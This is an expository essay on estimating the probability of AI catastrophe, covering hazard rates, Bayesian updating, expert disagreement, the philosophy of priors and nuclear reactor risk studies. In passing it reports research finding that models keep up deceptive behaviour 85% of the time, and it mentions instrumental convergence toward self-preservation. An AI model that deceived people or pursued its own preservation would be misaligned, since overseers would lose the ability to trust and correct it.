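# Estimating the probability of AI hazards: combining evidence and handling different priors

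## Hazard rates, priors and evidence

Published estimates of the probability that AI will cause the gravest harms range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, two groups worked through the question together for eight weeks in 2023 and still put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%.

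### Rates and exposure

Risk engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a harm, which is the injury or loss that follows. For example, a model that can write working malware is a hazard, and a hospital being locked out of its own computers is a harm that could result. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, and define risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. They object that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't measure how likely a harm is or how severe it would be.

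A hazard rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation during which failures could have occurred and been seen, so a million runs that nobody could check add nothing to it. Its unit may be a year, a mile or a single run of a model. The choice of unit matters because the rate per run can stay fixed while the number of harmful events per year grows tenfold, if people run the model ten times as often.

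If the rate is constant, and one event makes the next neither more nor less likely, the probability of at least one event during an exposure of length t is

1 − exp(−rate × t)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A worked case in NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, has a rate of 0.01 failures per hour and an exposure of 100 hours. The expected number of failures is exactly one, yet the probability of at least one failure is only 63%, because some hundred-hour stretches contain two or three failures and others contain none. When the expected number is small the two figures nearly coincide: an expected 0.01 events gives a probability of 0.00995.

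A constant rate is a good assumption for Geiger counters, one of NIST's own examples, but a doubtful one for AI systems. Developers replace models every few months and change the safeguards between releases, and users find new things to do with them, so a record built up under one version may be a poor guide to the next. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) discusses data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The data showed that the length of task AI agents could complete had been doubling every seven months. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own.) Ord notes that if failures arrive at a constant rate within a task, this trend means the failure rate halves every seven months. A rate that changes this quickly should not be assumed to hold for ten years. Harm may not fall along with the failure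 rate, since people may give more capable agents work where mistakes do more harm.

IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives a general version of the formula for rates that change over time, in which the probability of reaching time t without a failure is exp(−H), where H is the rate accumulated up to t. NIST advises dividing the period into pieces and treating the rate as constant within each. Suppose a system causes 0.01 harmful incidents a month for six months, and an update then raises the rate to 0.03 for the next six. The accumulated rate is 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24, so the probability of at least one incident in the year is 21%. Using the first rate for the whole year would give 11%. The calculation depends on the later rate, which nobody knows in month six.

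It can be hard to tell whether the rate is constant, even for a single, unchanging system. Ord proposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. Failing a software task usually harms no one, but the mathematics is the same. If that chance is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord judged close enough given the noise.

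Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis. Later fits seemed to show the failure rate declining as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of this kind cannot establish a decline either. For example, if half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a rate of 2 per hour, the average rate at the start is 1.05. After an hour, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the surviving attempts are mostly at easy tasks and their average rate is about 0.35, although no individual task's rate has changed. The success curves are equally compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

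Zhao shows that running every task several times helps to separate these possibilities, but only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. This condition failed in four experiments with two open models. When the task asked for twice as many steps, accuracy fell on the early steps that both versions shared, and longer lists in the prompts seem to be the main reason. A minute of exposure in a long task may therefore not carry the same risk of failure as a minute in a short one.

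### Frequencies, chances and degrees of belief

Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability, interpretations of* (1998) distinguishes five meanings of "probability", none of which covers every legitimate use. For AI hazards, it is enough to distinguish frequency, chance and degree of belief. A frequency is the share of past runs in which the failure happened. A chance, or propensity, is the tendency of a particular model to fail in particular conditions, whether or not anyone has run it often enough to find out. A degree of belief is how strongly a person with certain information expects the failure, and it can change while the system stays the same.

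Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. Someone has seen three of its six faces; one has a star and two are blank. The throw is random, and the chance of a star is one, two, three or four sixths, depending on the hidden faces. The person might reasonably estimate one third from the visible faces. Throwing the die many times or turning it over would improve that estimate, but thinking harder about the physics of the throw would not.

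Lohn holds that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from missing knowledge rather than chance, and Touzet and colleagues say much the same of advanced AI in general. They point to the short historical record, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and the fact that developers train these systems instead of designing them, and so have no blueprint to consult. Both kinds of uncertainty can be present at once. Lohn cites evidence that models keep up a deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, which is a frequency, but experts don't know how often a model would start deceiving people outside the laboratory or what society would do about it.

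A figure such as "20% by 2100" is thus a degree of belief, since there is only one century to observe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and say that their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Geoffrey Hinton puts the danger at 10–20% but, according to Scribner, calls such estimates "a wild guess". That may be too harsh in general, because a known frequency should constrain belief. Someone who knows only that a model fails in one run out of a thousand has good reason to put the chance of failure on the next run at 0.1%. Unprecedented events have no such frequency, so the starting point matters much more.

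### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a degree of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of the claim before a stated piece of evidence is taken into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

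If a dangerous system fails a test half the time and a safe system fails it 5% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05 = 10 in favour of danger. A pass has a ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so it roughly halves the odds of danger. The same test can therefore give strong evidence of danger but only weak evidence of safety. Hazard rates also yield likelihoods. Ten years without an event have a probability of 90% if the rate is 0.01 events a year and 37% if it is 0.1, so they favour the lower rate by about 2.5 to 1.

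Suppose two assessors of the same claim have priors of 0.1% and 20%, and both accept that some new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. The first assessor's odds rise from 1/999 to 10/999, a probability of about 1%. The second's rise from 1/4 to 10/4, a probability of about 71%. Both have updated correctly and they agree on the strength of the evidence, yet the gap between their probabilities has widened from about 20 percentage points to 70. The ratio between their odds has not changed, because the evidence multiplied both by 10, so the second assessor's odds are still about 250 times the first's.

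More evidence of the same strength does bring them together in the end:

| Pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 20% |
| One | 1% | 71% |
| Two | 9% | 96% |
| Three | 50% | 99.6% |

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both assuming the claim is true and assuming it is false. Three news stories about one incident are closer to a single piece of evidence. The first assessor also needs three strong results in a row to reach even odds, and results that strong may be scarce for catastrophes that have never happened.

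### Where the disagreement comes from

Two people may reach different posteriors because they know different facts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with many different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the least about concepts like this. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The survey's response rate was also only about 10%. If missing information were the main cause of disagreement, sharing it should reduce the disagreement.

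People can also interpret the same facts differently, which in Bayesian terms means assigning them different likelihood ratios. For example, from much the same METR data on agents, Ord first inferred a constant failure rate and then a falling one, while Zhao concludes that the success curves alone support neither. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, those worried about catastrophe gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. An argument that greatly raises the odds of catastrophe for the first group therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the second.

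People can also disagree because they start from different priors. The sceptics in that study relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans came. Presumably each side knew the other's examples, but they disagreed about which part of the past is the better guide. This kind of disagreement overlaps with the previous kind, because a judgement about old evidence becomes part of the prior for new evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether one of two such priors must be mistaken when the total evidence is the same.

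Some apparent disagreement arises only because people are estimating the probability of different outcomes. Scribner points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Even one person's estimate can change meaning when others report it. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that he gave 25% for human extinction.

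Saeri and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Their experts put the probability of such harm from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years if present practices continue. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", without mentioning that financial losses or intangible damage could also meet the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses "catastrophe" only for events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Its threshold for a smaller kind of event is $100 billion in damage or 50 deaths, and the median expert gave such an event a 62% probability by 2050.

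Dates cause similar confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates and warns that many come with no time frame. Converting between periods with the formula for a constant rate can give absurd results. The 21.5% over five years corresponds to about 4.8% a year, and 75 years at that rate would make a catastrophe 97% likely. An expert who gave the 21.5% estimate doesn't have to accept the 97%. Someone unsure whether the yearly rate is high or negligible would come to think it negligible after decades without a catastrophe. The rate that person expects therefore falls over time, as the average failure rate did among the surviving tasks.

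Lohn suspects that loose terminology explains some of the disagreement about AI risk, and that seems right for numbers gathered from interviews and headlines. It cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the groups that estimated 20% and 0.12% answered the same question, with the same definition and date.

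## Whether the same facts fix a single probability

Suppose an AI system has completed 10,000 independent trials without a failure, and its operator plans to run a million more. Three assessors can accept this record, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still put the probability of at least one failure in the next million trials at 99%, 90% and 0.01%, only because their priors for the failure rate differ. Philosophers have argued for a century about whether at least two of the three must be wrong.

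### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Let f be the probability that the system fails in a single trial, and assume it is the same in every trial. Someone who knew f would put the probability of N clean trials in a row at (1 − f)^N. Nobody knows f, so each assessor averages this quantity over the possible values of f, weighting each value by its prior probability. Call the average S(N). Given that the first 10,000 trials were clean, the probability that the next million are clean too is

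S(1,010,000) / S(10,000)

and the probability of at least one failure is one minus this ratio.

A uniform prior spreads probability evenly over all values of f from 0 to 1. The average is then

S(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − f)^N df = 1/(N + 1)

so the ratio is 10,001/1,010,001, or 0.0099, and the probability of at least one failure is 99%. For just one further trial, the same method puts the probability of success at 10,001/10,002. This is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession: after N successes in a row, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* includes a general proof.

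The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. Its density is 1/(π√(f(1 − f))), and for large N the average is very nearly

S(N) = 1/√(πN)

The ratio is √(10,000/1,010,000), or 0.0995, which makes the probability of at least one failure 90%.

A mixed prior puts half its weight on f being exactly 0, meaning the system cannot fail, and spreads the other half uniformly. A clean record of 10,000 trials is certain if the system cannot fail and has probability 1/10,001 under the uniform half, so the likelihood ratio is 10,001 in favour of "cannot fail". Since the prior odds were even, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/10,002 that the system can fail at all. Multiplying by the 99% from the uniform case gives 0.0099%, or about one in ten thousand.

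| Prior | Prior probability that f is below one in a million | Probability of failure in the next trial | Probability of at least one failure in the next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0001% | 1 in 10,002 | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.06% | 1 in 20,002 | 90% |
| Mixed | just over 50% | about 1 in 100 million | 0.01% |

The record is strong evidence against high failure rates. If the system failed once in a thousand trials on average, the probability of 10,000 clean trials would be only 0.005%. But the record is hardly any help in distinguishing between low rates. A system that fails once in a million trials would produce the same clean record 99% of the time, so the likelihood ratio between "cannot fail" and "fails once in a million" is just 1.01. The difference matters to the operator because a rate of one in a million makes a failure in the next million trials 63% probable. The estimated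 probability of a future failure therefore depends heavily on the prior probabilities assigned to these low rates.

The uniform prior only looks neutral. It assigns a probability of one half to the system failing more often than it succeeds, and one in a million to its failure rate being below one in a million. Few people would choose those probabilities for a system engineers had built to work.

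More testing would help if the number of future trials stayed fixed. After a billion trials without a failure, the uniform prior gives a 0.1% probability of at least one failure in the next million, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.05%. More testing would not help if the operator planned to run more trials in proportion to the number already completed. The uniform prior gives a probability of about 99% for at least one failure in a run a hundred times as long as the clean record, regardless of the record's length.

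### Total evidence

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who worked on a logic of probability, required people to base any probability they apply on all the relevant evidence they have. Otherwise, they could get almost any number they liked by choosing which facts to include.

Suppose the engineers also know of one earlier trial, run before the official series, in which the system failed. That failure rules out the hypothesis that the system cannot fail, so the mixed prior now gives a 99.99% probability of failure in the next million trials instead of 0.01%. The uniform prior also gives 99.99%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 99.9%. The report of 10,000 clean trials contained nothing false, and the calculation from it was valid. But the engineers should not act on the 0.01% figure, because it was based on only part of what they knew.

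The total evidence also includes facts about how the evidence was gathered. A series of tests without failures is weaker evidence if the testers ran fifty series and reported only the best one.

Carnap regarded the requirement of total evidence as part of the methodology of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. For Carnap, inductive logic gives the probability of a hypothesis on any stated evidence, but choosing which evidence to use takes a further rule. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, was suspicious of that rule. Weather forecasters estimate probabilities without listing their evidence, and somebody catching a ball relies on estimates that may never become conscious. That seems a good objection to using total evidence as a procedure. The requirement is still useful as a standard for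 criticism, since a known and relevant fact that an estimate ignores is a reason to revise the estimate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes another difficulty, raised by Richard Jeffrey. Carnap's total evidence consists of what a person is certain of, but experience may not make a person certain of anything. An engineer might think it 5% probable that a garbled log entry from before the series records a real failure. If the engineer weights the two cases by 5% and 95%, the mixed prior gives about a 5% probability of a failure in the next million trials. If the engineer leaves the entry out because nobody is sure of it, the probability is 0.01%.

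None of this settles which prior the assessors should use. All three used the whole record. Meacham points out in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that when people update by Bayes' rule, their priors and evidence together fix their new probabilities. The remaining dispute is about how wide the range of permissible priors is.

Some apparent differences in priors are differences in evidence that people haven't shared. An assessor who gives "cannot fail" a probability of one half may know something about the system's design, and if so can say what it is. But even when everyone treats such knowledge as evidence instead of building it into their prior, each assessor still needs a prior to update.

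### Logical and evidential probability

John Maynard Keynes and Carnap both held that logic determines the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. In Carnap's *On Inductive Logic*, the degree of confirmation c(h, e) is a logical relation between a hypothesis h and evidence e, separate from any frequency in the world. If they were right, the record of 10,000 trials would support a prediction of future failure to one particular degree, whatever the assessors thought.

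Carnap tried to calculate such degrees. For three trials that each end in success or failure, there are eight complete descriptions of what might happen. Giving each description the same probability, 1/8, makes it impossible to learn from earlier trials, because after a success in the first, the probability of success in the third is still 1/2. Carnap's favoured measure instead gives equal weight to the four possible totals, from no successes to three, and then divides each weight equally among the descriptions with that total. The description "three successes" gets 1/4, and each of the three descriptions with exactly two successes gets 1/12. With this measure, a success in the first trial raises the probability of success in the third from 1/2 to 2/3.

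That is Laplace's rule for N = 1. Applied to the 10,000 trials, Carnap's measure is equivalent to the uniform prior and gives 99%.

But infinitely many other measures also allow learning, and Carnap could say for this one only that it was simple and natural. Carnap's later work allowed a whole family of them. If s trials have produced a certain kind of outcome s_j times, and there are k possible kinds, the probability that the next trial produces it is

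(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

where λ is any positive number. A high λ keeps the probability near an equal split among the k kinds, and a low λ lets it follow the observed frequency sooner. With two kinds of outcome, λ = 2 reproduces the uniform prior and λ = 1 the Jeffreys prior. Setting λ = 0.1 makes the probability of a failure in the next million trials about 21%. Logic doesn't seem to require any of these settings.

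Carnap's formula excludes the mixed prior before anyone has run a trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every positive λ gives zero probability to a universal statement about infinitely many cases, whatever the finite evidence. "This system never fails", taken over an endless series of trials, would be such a statement. The formula does allow the figure of 0.01%, which a λ of about 0.00004 would also give.

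Frank Ramsey had a simpler complaint against Keynes: he could not perceive the supposed logical relations, and other people disagreed about what they were.

In the physicist Edwin Jaynes's version of the principle, a person should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit what they know. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out a distribution is. If a person knows only that a die has six faces, each face gets a probability of 1/6. Jaynes's best-known example adds the information that the die's long-run average is 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The probabilities that maximise entropy then rise steadily from about 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six. Two people who apply the same constraints to the same list of possibilities get the same probabilities, but they still have to choose the list and the constraints.

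Timothy Williamson, a more recent defender of objective probabilities, gives up the claim that they are a matter of logic. Williamson assumes an initial distribution that measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. The evidential probability of a hypothesis for a person is its probability in that distribution, conditional on everything the person knows. People can be wrong about it, and even everyone can be wrong at once. Williamson rejects demands for an operational definition, so on this view there may be a correct answer about the 10,000 trials but no procedure for finding it. James Joyce and others doubt that such probabilities exist. Even if they do, an assessor can't use the theory to choose between the three priors.

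### Indifference and the cube factory

Many attempts to pick out one prior rely on the principle of indifference, which Keynes named and criticised. It assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one over another. It works well for a prize behind one of three doors.

Bas van Fraassen's cube factory shows where the principle of indifference fails. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and we know nothing else about their sizes. What is the probability that the next cube's sides are at most half a foot long?

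- Indifference over the length of the side gives 1/2.
- A side of half a foot means a face of 1/4 square foot, and indifference over the area of the face gives 1/4.
- It also means a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, and indifference over volume gives 1/8.

These are three descriptions of the same event, and one event can't have three different probabilities. According to Schwarz in *Simplicity and indifference*, the difficulty is saying which similarity between alternatives justifies giving them equal probability.

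Failure rates have the same problem. Suppose a system has run 10,000 trials without a failure. An engineer who thinks in orders of magnitude may have started by treating a rate between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand as just as likely as a rate between one in a million and one in ten million. If the engineer applied this to all rates from one in a billion up to 1, the probability of at least one failure in the next million trials is 42%. If the range starts at one in a trillion, the probability is 26%. The system and its record are the same in both calculations, and only the engineer's choice of lower limit differs.

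Jeffreys's method avoids part of this difficulty, because it gives equivalent priors however a statistician chooses to express the failure rate. But the prior still depends on the design of the experiment, including when the testers planned to stop, which is a strange basis for an opinion about the system. If they planned to stop at the first failure instead of after a fixed number of trials, the method gives a different prior, proportional to 1/(f√(1 − f)).

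Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that people who have the same knowledge in two problems assign the same probabilities in both. His method finds every transformation that turns a problem into an equivalent one, then looks for an assignment of probabilities that all of them leave unchanged. Sometimes exactly one exists. For the unknown rate f of an event, Jaynes's argument led to a prior proportional to 1/(f(1 − f)). When the event is a failure, this prior puts infinite weight on rates near zero, and a record without failures doesn't remove it. The calculation for the 10,000 trials then has no answer until somebody adds a lower limit, as in the engineer's case.

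Physics suggests another reason for caution about the principle of indifference. Two distinguishable particles can be arranged in two states in four ways, and the principle assigns each arrangement a probability of 1/4. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are only three arrangements, and each gets 1/3. Photons behave in the second way, and electrons in yet another, since two of them can't share a state. Physicists couldn't have learned this from the principle and had to find out by experiment which alternatives are equally probable.

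Defenders of the principle reply that assigning unequal probabilities would imply knowledge that nobody has. Critics answer that someone who is completely ignorant should use a range of probabilities, or none. In the cube factory example, the critics seem right to use the range from 1/8 to 1/2, since any single number in it depends on how the cubes are described.

### Coherence as the only constraint

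Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage held that a probability is one person's degree of belief, and that rationality requires only that the person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another.

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who prices bets on "a failure" and "no failure" at 0.6 each would pay 1.20 for the pair and be certain to get back exactly 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. A person can fall victim to one if and only if their prices break the rules of probability.

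Savage reached a similar result from preferences between options. He showed that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, exactly one probability function, together with a scale of values, represents the person as choosing the option with the highest expected value. Critics ask why this representation deserves special status when other kinds of representation fit the same preferences.

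All three assessors of the 10,000 trials pass these tests, but so would an assessor who was certain from the start that the system would fail on trial 10,001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that de Finetti's theory permits states of mind that people would normally call crazy, because it doesn't require degrees of belief to be constrained by facts about the world.

Some subjectivists also require open-mindedness, meaning that everything possible must get a probability above zero. The uniform prior breaks this rule because it gives zero probability to "cannot fail". But giving that claim a prior probability of just one in a million satisfies the rule and lowers the answer only from 99% to 98%.

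Ramsey also thought of probability as degree of belief, but he wanted more than coherence. For a person who habitually infers that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, he said, the best degree of belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. This connects belief with the world, provided it is clear which class of past cases supplies the proportion. By this standard, the better prior in the example would be the one that more closely matches how often systems of this kind turn out to be free of faults.

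### Is permissible belief arbitrary?

Most of the recent debate concerns positions between one correct prior and almost complete freedom. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defines uniqueness as the claim that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, only one attitude is rational. Permissivists deny this, but they can still think that many priors are irrational and that some questions have only one rational answer, such as how probable it is that a coin known to be fair lands heads.

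In an example Schoenfield borrows from Gideon Rosen, palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that all but one group of them are irrational. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that people rarely have exactly the same evidence, since each brings a lifetime of other experience. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every such disagreement. The evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that all palaeontologists can read, and if their other experiences counted as relevant, it would be hard to say who was better informed. Schoenfield also asks what general principle could fix, to every decimal place, the rational probability that more than three hundred elephants exist.

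*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* observes that a single permissive case would refute uniqueness, which has to hold in every case. That helps permissivists in philosophy but does little to help the three assessors, who need to know whether their own case is permissive and by how much. Tokhadze's *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* defends a moderate position on which the same evidence can't justify both believing a claim and believing its negation. This would allow 90% and 99% together, but not 99% and 0.01% if probabilities that high and that low amount to belief and disbelief.

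Roger White objects that if the same evidence could permit different beliefs, belief would be arbitrary. In his example, the evidence permits believing a claim and also permits believing its negation. One pill would make a person believe the claim, and another would make the person believe its negation. Taking one at random would lead to a belief that the evidence permits, and so would studying the evidence carefully. Everyone thinks that studying is the better way to the truth, but White argues that a permissivist can't explain why.

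Schoenfield replies that people evaluate evidence by epistemic standards, which for a Bayesian are their priors. Having a standard involves thinking that it tends to lead to the truth. A person therefore has reason to prefer studying the evidence to taking a random pill, because the pill may leave them with a belief that conflicts with their own standard, or with a new standard that they now consider less reliable. They can also admit that somebody else's standard is equally rational while thinking it less likely to lead to the truth.

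Schoenfield concedes that people who consider another standard just as rational as their own have no independent reason to trust their own more, but adds that defenders of uniqueness have no such reason either. They believe that only one standard is rational, but they have to rely on their own standard to argue that it is the right one.

This seems a good answer for someone who already has a prior. It doesn't help an operator choose among the three assessors' numbers, because each assessor can give Schoenfield's reply equally well. Robert Aumann's theorem that people who know each other's posteriors can't agree to disagree doesn't help either, because it assumes that they began with the same prior.

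In *Evidence Can Be Permissive*, a response to White, Thomas Kelly suggests another way that people with the same evidence could reasonably assign different probabilities. They might give different weight to two goals that William James distinguished, believing truths and avoiding errors. In *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, Horowitz gives the example of two people who share the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and gives the Democrat a 70% chance; the other cares more about avoiding error and gives 60%. Perhaps both are reasonable, given what they care about.

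Horowitz argues that this doesn't work in the standard theory of accuracy. That theory measures accuracy with strictly proper scoring rules, under which people who hold a certain probability always expect that very probability to score best. For instance, someone who gives the Democrat 70% and considers switching to x expects a squared error of

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x²

which is smallest at x = 0.7. A logarithmic score punishes confident errors far more severely, yet its expected value is also best at 0.7. Caring more about errors therefore gives this person no reason to move to 60%. The two voters may still differ because they started from different priors, but that returns the argument to where it began.

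Ginger Schultheis raises a further objection to permissivism, and Bradley (2021) replies to it in *Uniqueness and Modesty*. Suppose the rational probabilities for some claim form a range, and a person isn't sure where the range ends. A probability near the middle is safely inside the range, but one near the edge might be irrational, so a person near the edge seems to have a reason to move inwards. Bradley thinks that permissivists can plausibly block this argument, and that it depends on whether people should be certain that their own probabilities are rational. Someone who is certain of this has nothing to gain by moving. Such certainty seems optimistic for the three assessors.

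### Simplicity and the choice of language

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed a prior that doesn't need a list of equally likely cases. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives it a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of its shortest description in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, mentions a prior of this form for a machine trained to report posteriors, and specifies that the length is measured "in some language".

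The result depends on the choice of language. In a language with a short word for "never", the hypothesis that the system cannot fail may be as short as the hypothesis that it fails at some unknown rate. The two then start with equal odds, and the probability of a failure in the next million trials is 0.01%, as with the mixed prior. Another language might need 14 more bits to express "never", which is less than two letters of ordinary computer text. The prior odds of "cannot fail" then drop to 1 in 2^14, or 1 in 16,384. The clean record multiplies these odds by 10,001, which doesn't quite bring them back to even, and the probability of a failure in the next million trials is 61%.

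Solomonoff's defenders have a partial answer. A program in one general-purpose programming language can translate from any other, so the lengths of descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. That limit doesn't grow as evidence comes in, and enough evidence will usually outweigh it. The guarantee is weak when evidence is scarce. A 100-bit translator would allow prior odds to differ by a factor of about 10^30, while the whole record of 10,000 trials provides about 13 bits of evidence.

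Carnap's programme met a similar objection, because its degrees of confirmation depend on the predicates of the language, and scientists change their predicates as they learn more. Nelson Goodman argued that there is no purely formal way to tell which predicates are fit for prediction. A preference for simplicity may still be reasonable, and it rules out many bizarre priors that coherence allows. But people who share this preference can disagree about which hypotheses are simple.

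### Probabilities relative to a stated prior

A weaker kind of objectivity is possible without settling these disputes. A stated prior, a stated dataset and a model of how the data arose together determine the posterior mathematically. The statement "with a uniform prior and 10,000 independent clean trials, the probability of a failure in the next million is 99%" is true even for people who think the uniform prior is absurd. An assessor who reports only "99%" leaves out the assumptions and data that others need to check the claim.

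Stating the prior also lets people find out how much of it matters. Let w be the prior probability of "cannot fail", with the remaining weight spread uniformly:

| Prior probability of "cannot fail" | Probability of at least one failure in the next million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.01% |

An assessor who gives "cannot fail" even a 1% chance beforehand will therefore end up thinking that a failure is improbable. This narrows a vague dispute about priors to a question engineers could argue about, which is whether there is any reason to think that a system of this kind might be literally incapable of failing.

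If the designers only meant "almost never", the mixed prior needs to change. Moving the half of its probability that sits on a failure rate of exactly zero to a rate of one in a million raises the probability of a failure in the next million trials from 0.01% to 63%. The 10,000 clean trials are only 1.01 times as likely under a rate of zero as under a rate of one in a million, so the case for the 0.01% figure would have to come from knowledge of how the system works.

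## Accident rates from few or no accidents: nuclear reactors and driverless cars

Reactor engineers were among the first to estimate an accident rate from knowledge of how a system works. By 1975, commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) That record ruled out few possible melt rates. If cores melted once in 500 reactor-years on average, there would still be a 67% chance of no melts in 200 reactor-years.

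### A rate built from parts

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first attempt by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to estimate reactor accident rates without relying only on past accidents. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years on it and used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had data on pumps, valves and operators' errors, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if it had never failed.

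Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail after one burst in 10,000, and the core melts once in ten million reactor-years. Now suppose the pumps share a power supply that fails after one burst in 1,000. The core then melts about 11 times as often, and halving each pump's failure rate would reduce the meltdown rate by only 7%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables both pumps like this. An analyst who overlooks one can be wrong by a large factor, even with perfect data on every part.

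The team traced thousands of such paths and added up their probabilities. The total was about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year of a melt among the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by 1980. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way, or from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year. They conceded that nobody could prove the list of accident paths complete, but thought a missing path was unlikely to change the overall risk much.

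Touzet and colleagues propose adapting both event trees and fault trees to AI. Event trees seem easier to adapt, because analysts can set out the steps from a model's action to a harm. Fault trees need failure rates for individual components, and a neural network has no parts like pumps or valves with their own failure records.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power and started the study partly to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an account by the agency's historian, the study's executive summary presented the low probabilities so confidently that it hid how uncertain they were. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

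Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them. The study they reviewed had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which pushed the estimate down. But it had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident and had often used the cautious values that regulators prefer, both of which pushed the estimate up. The group was sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

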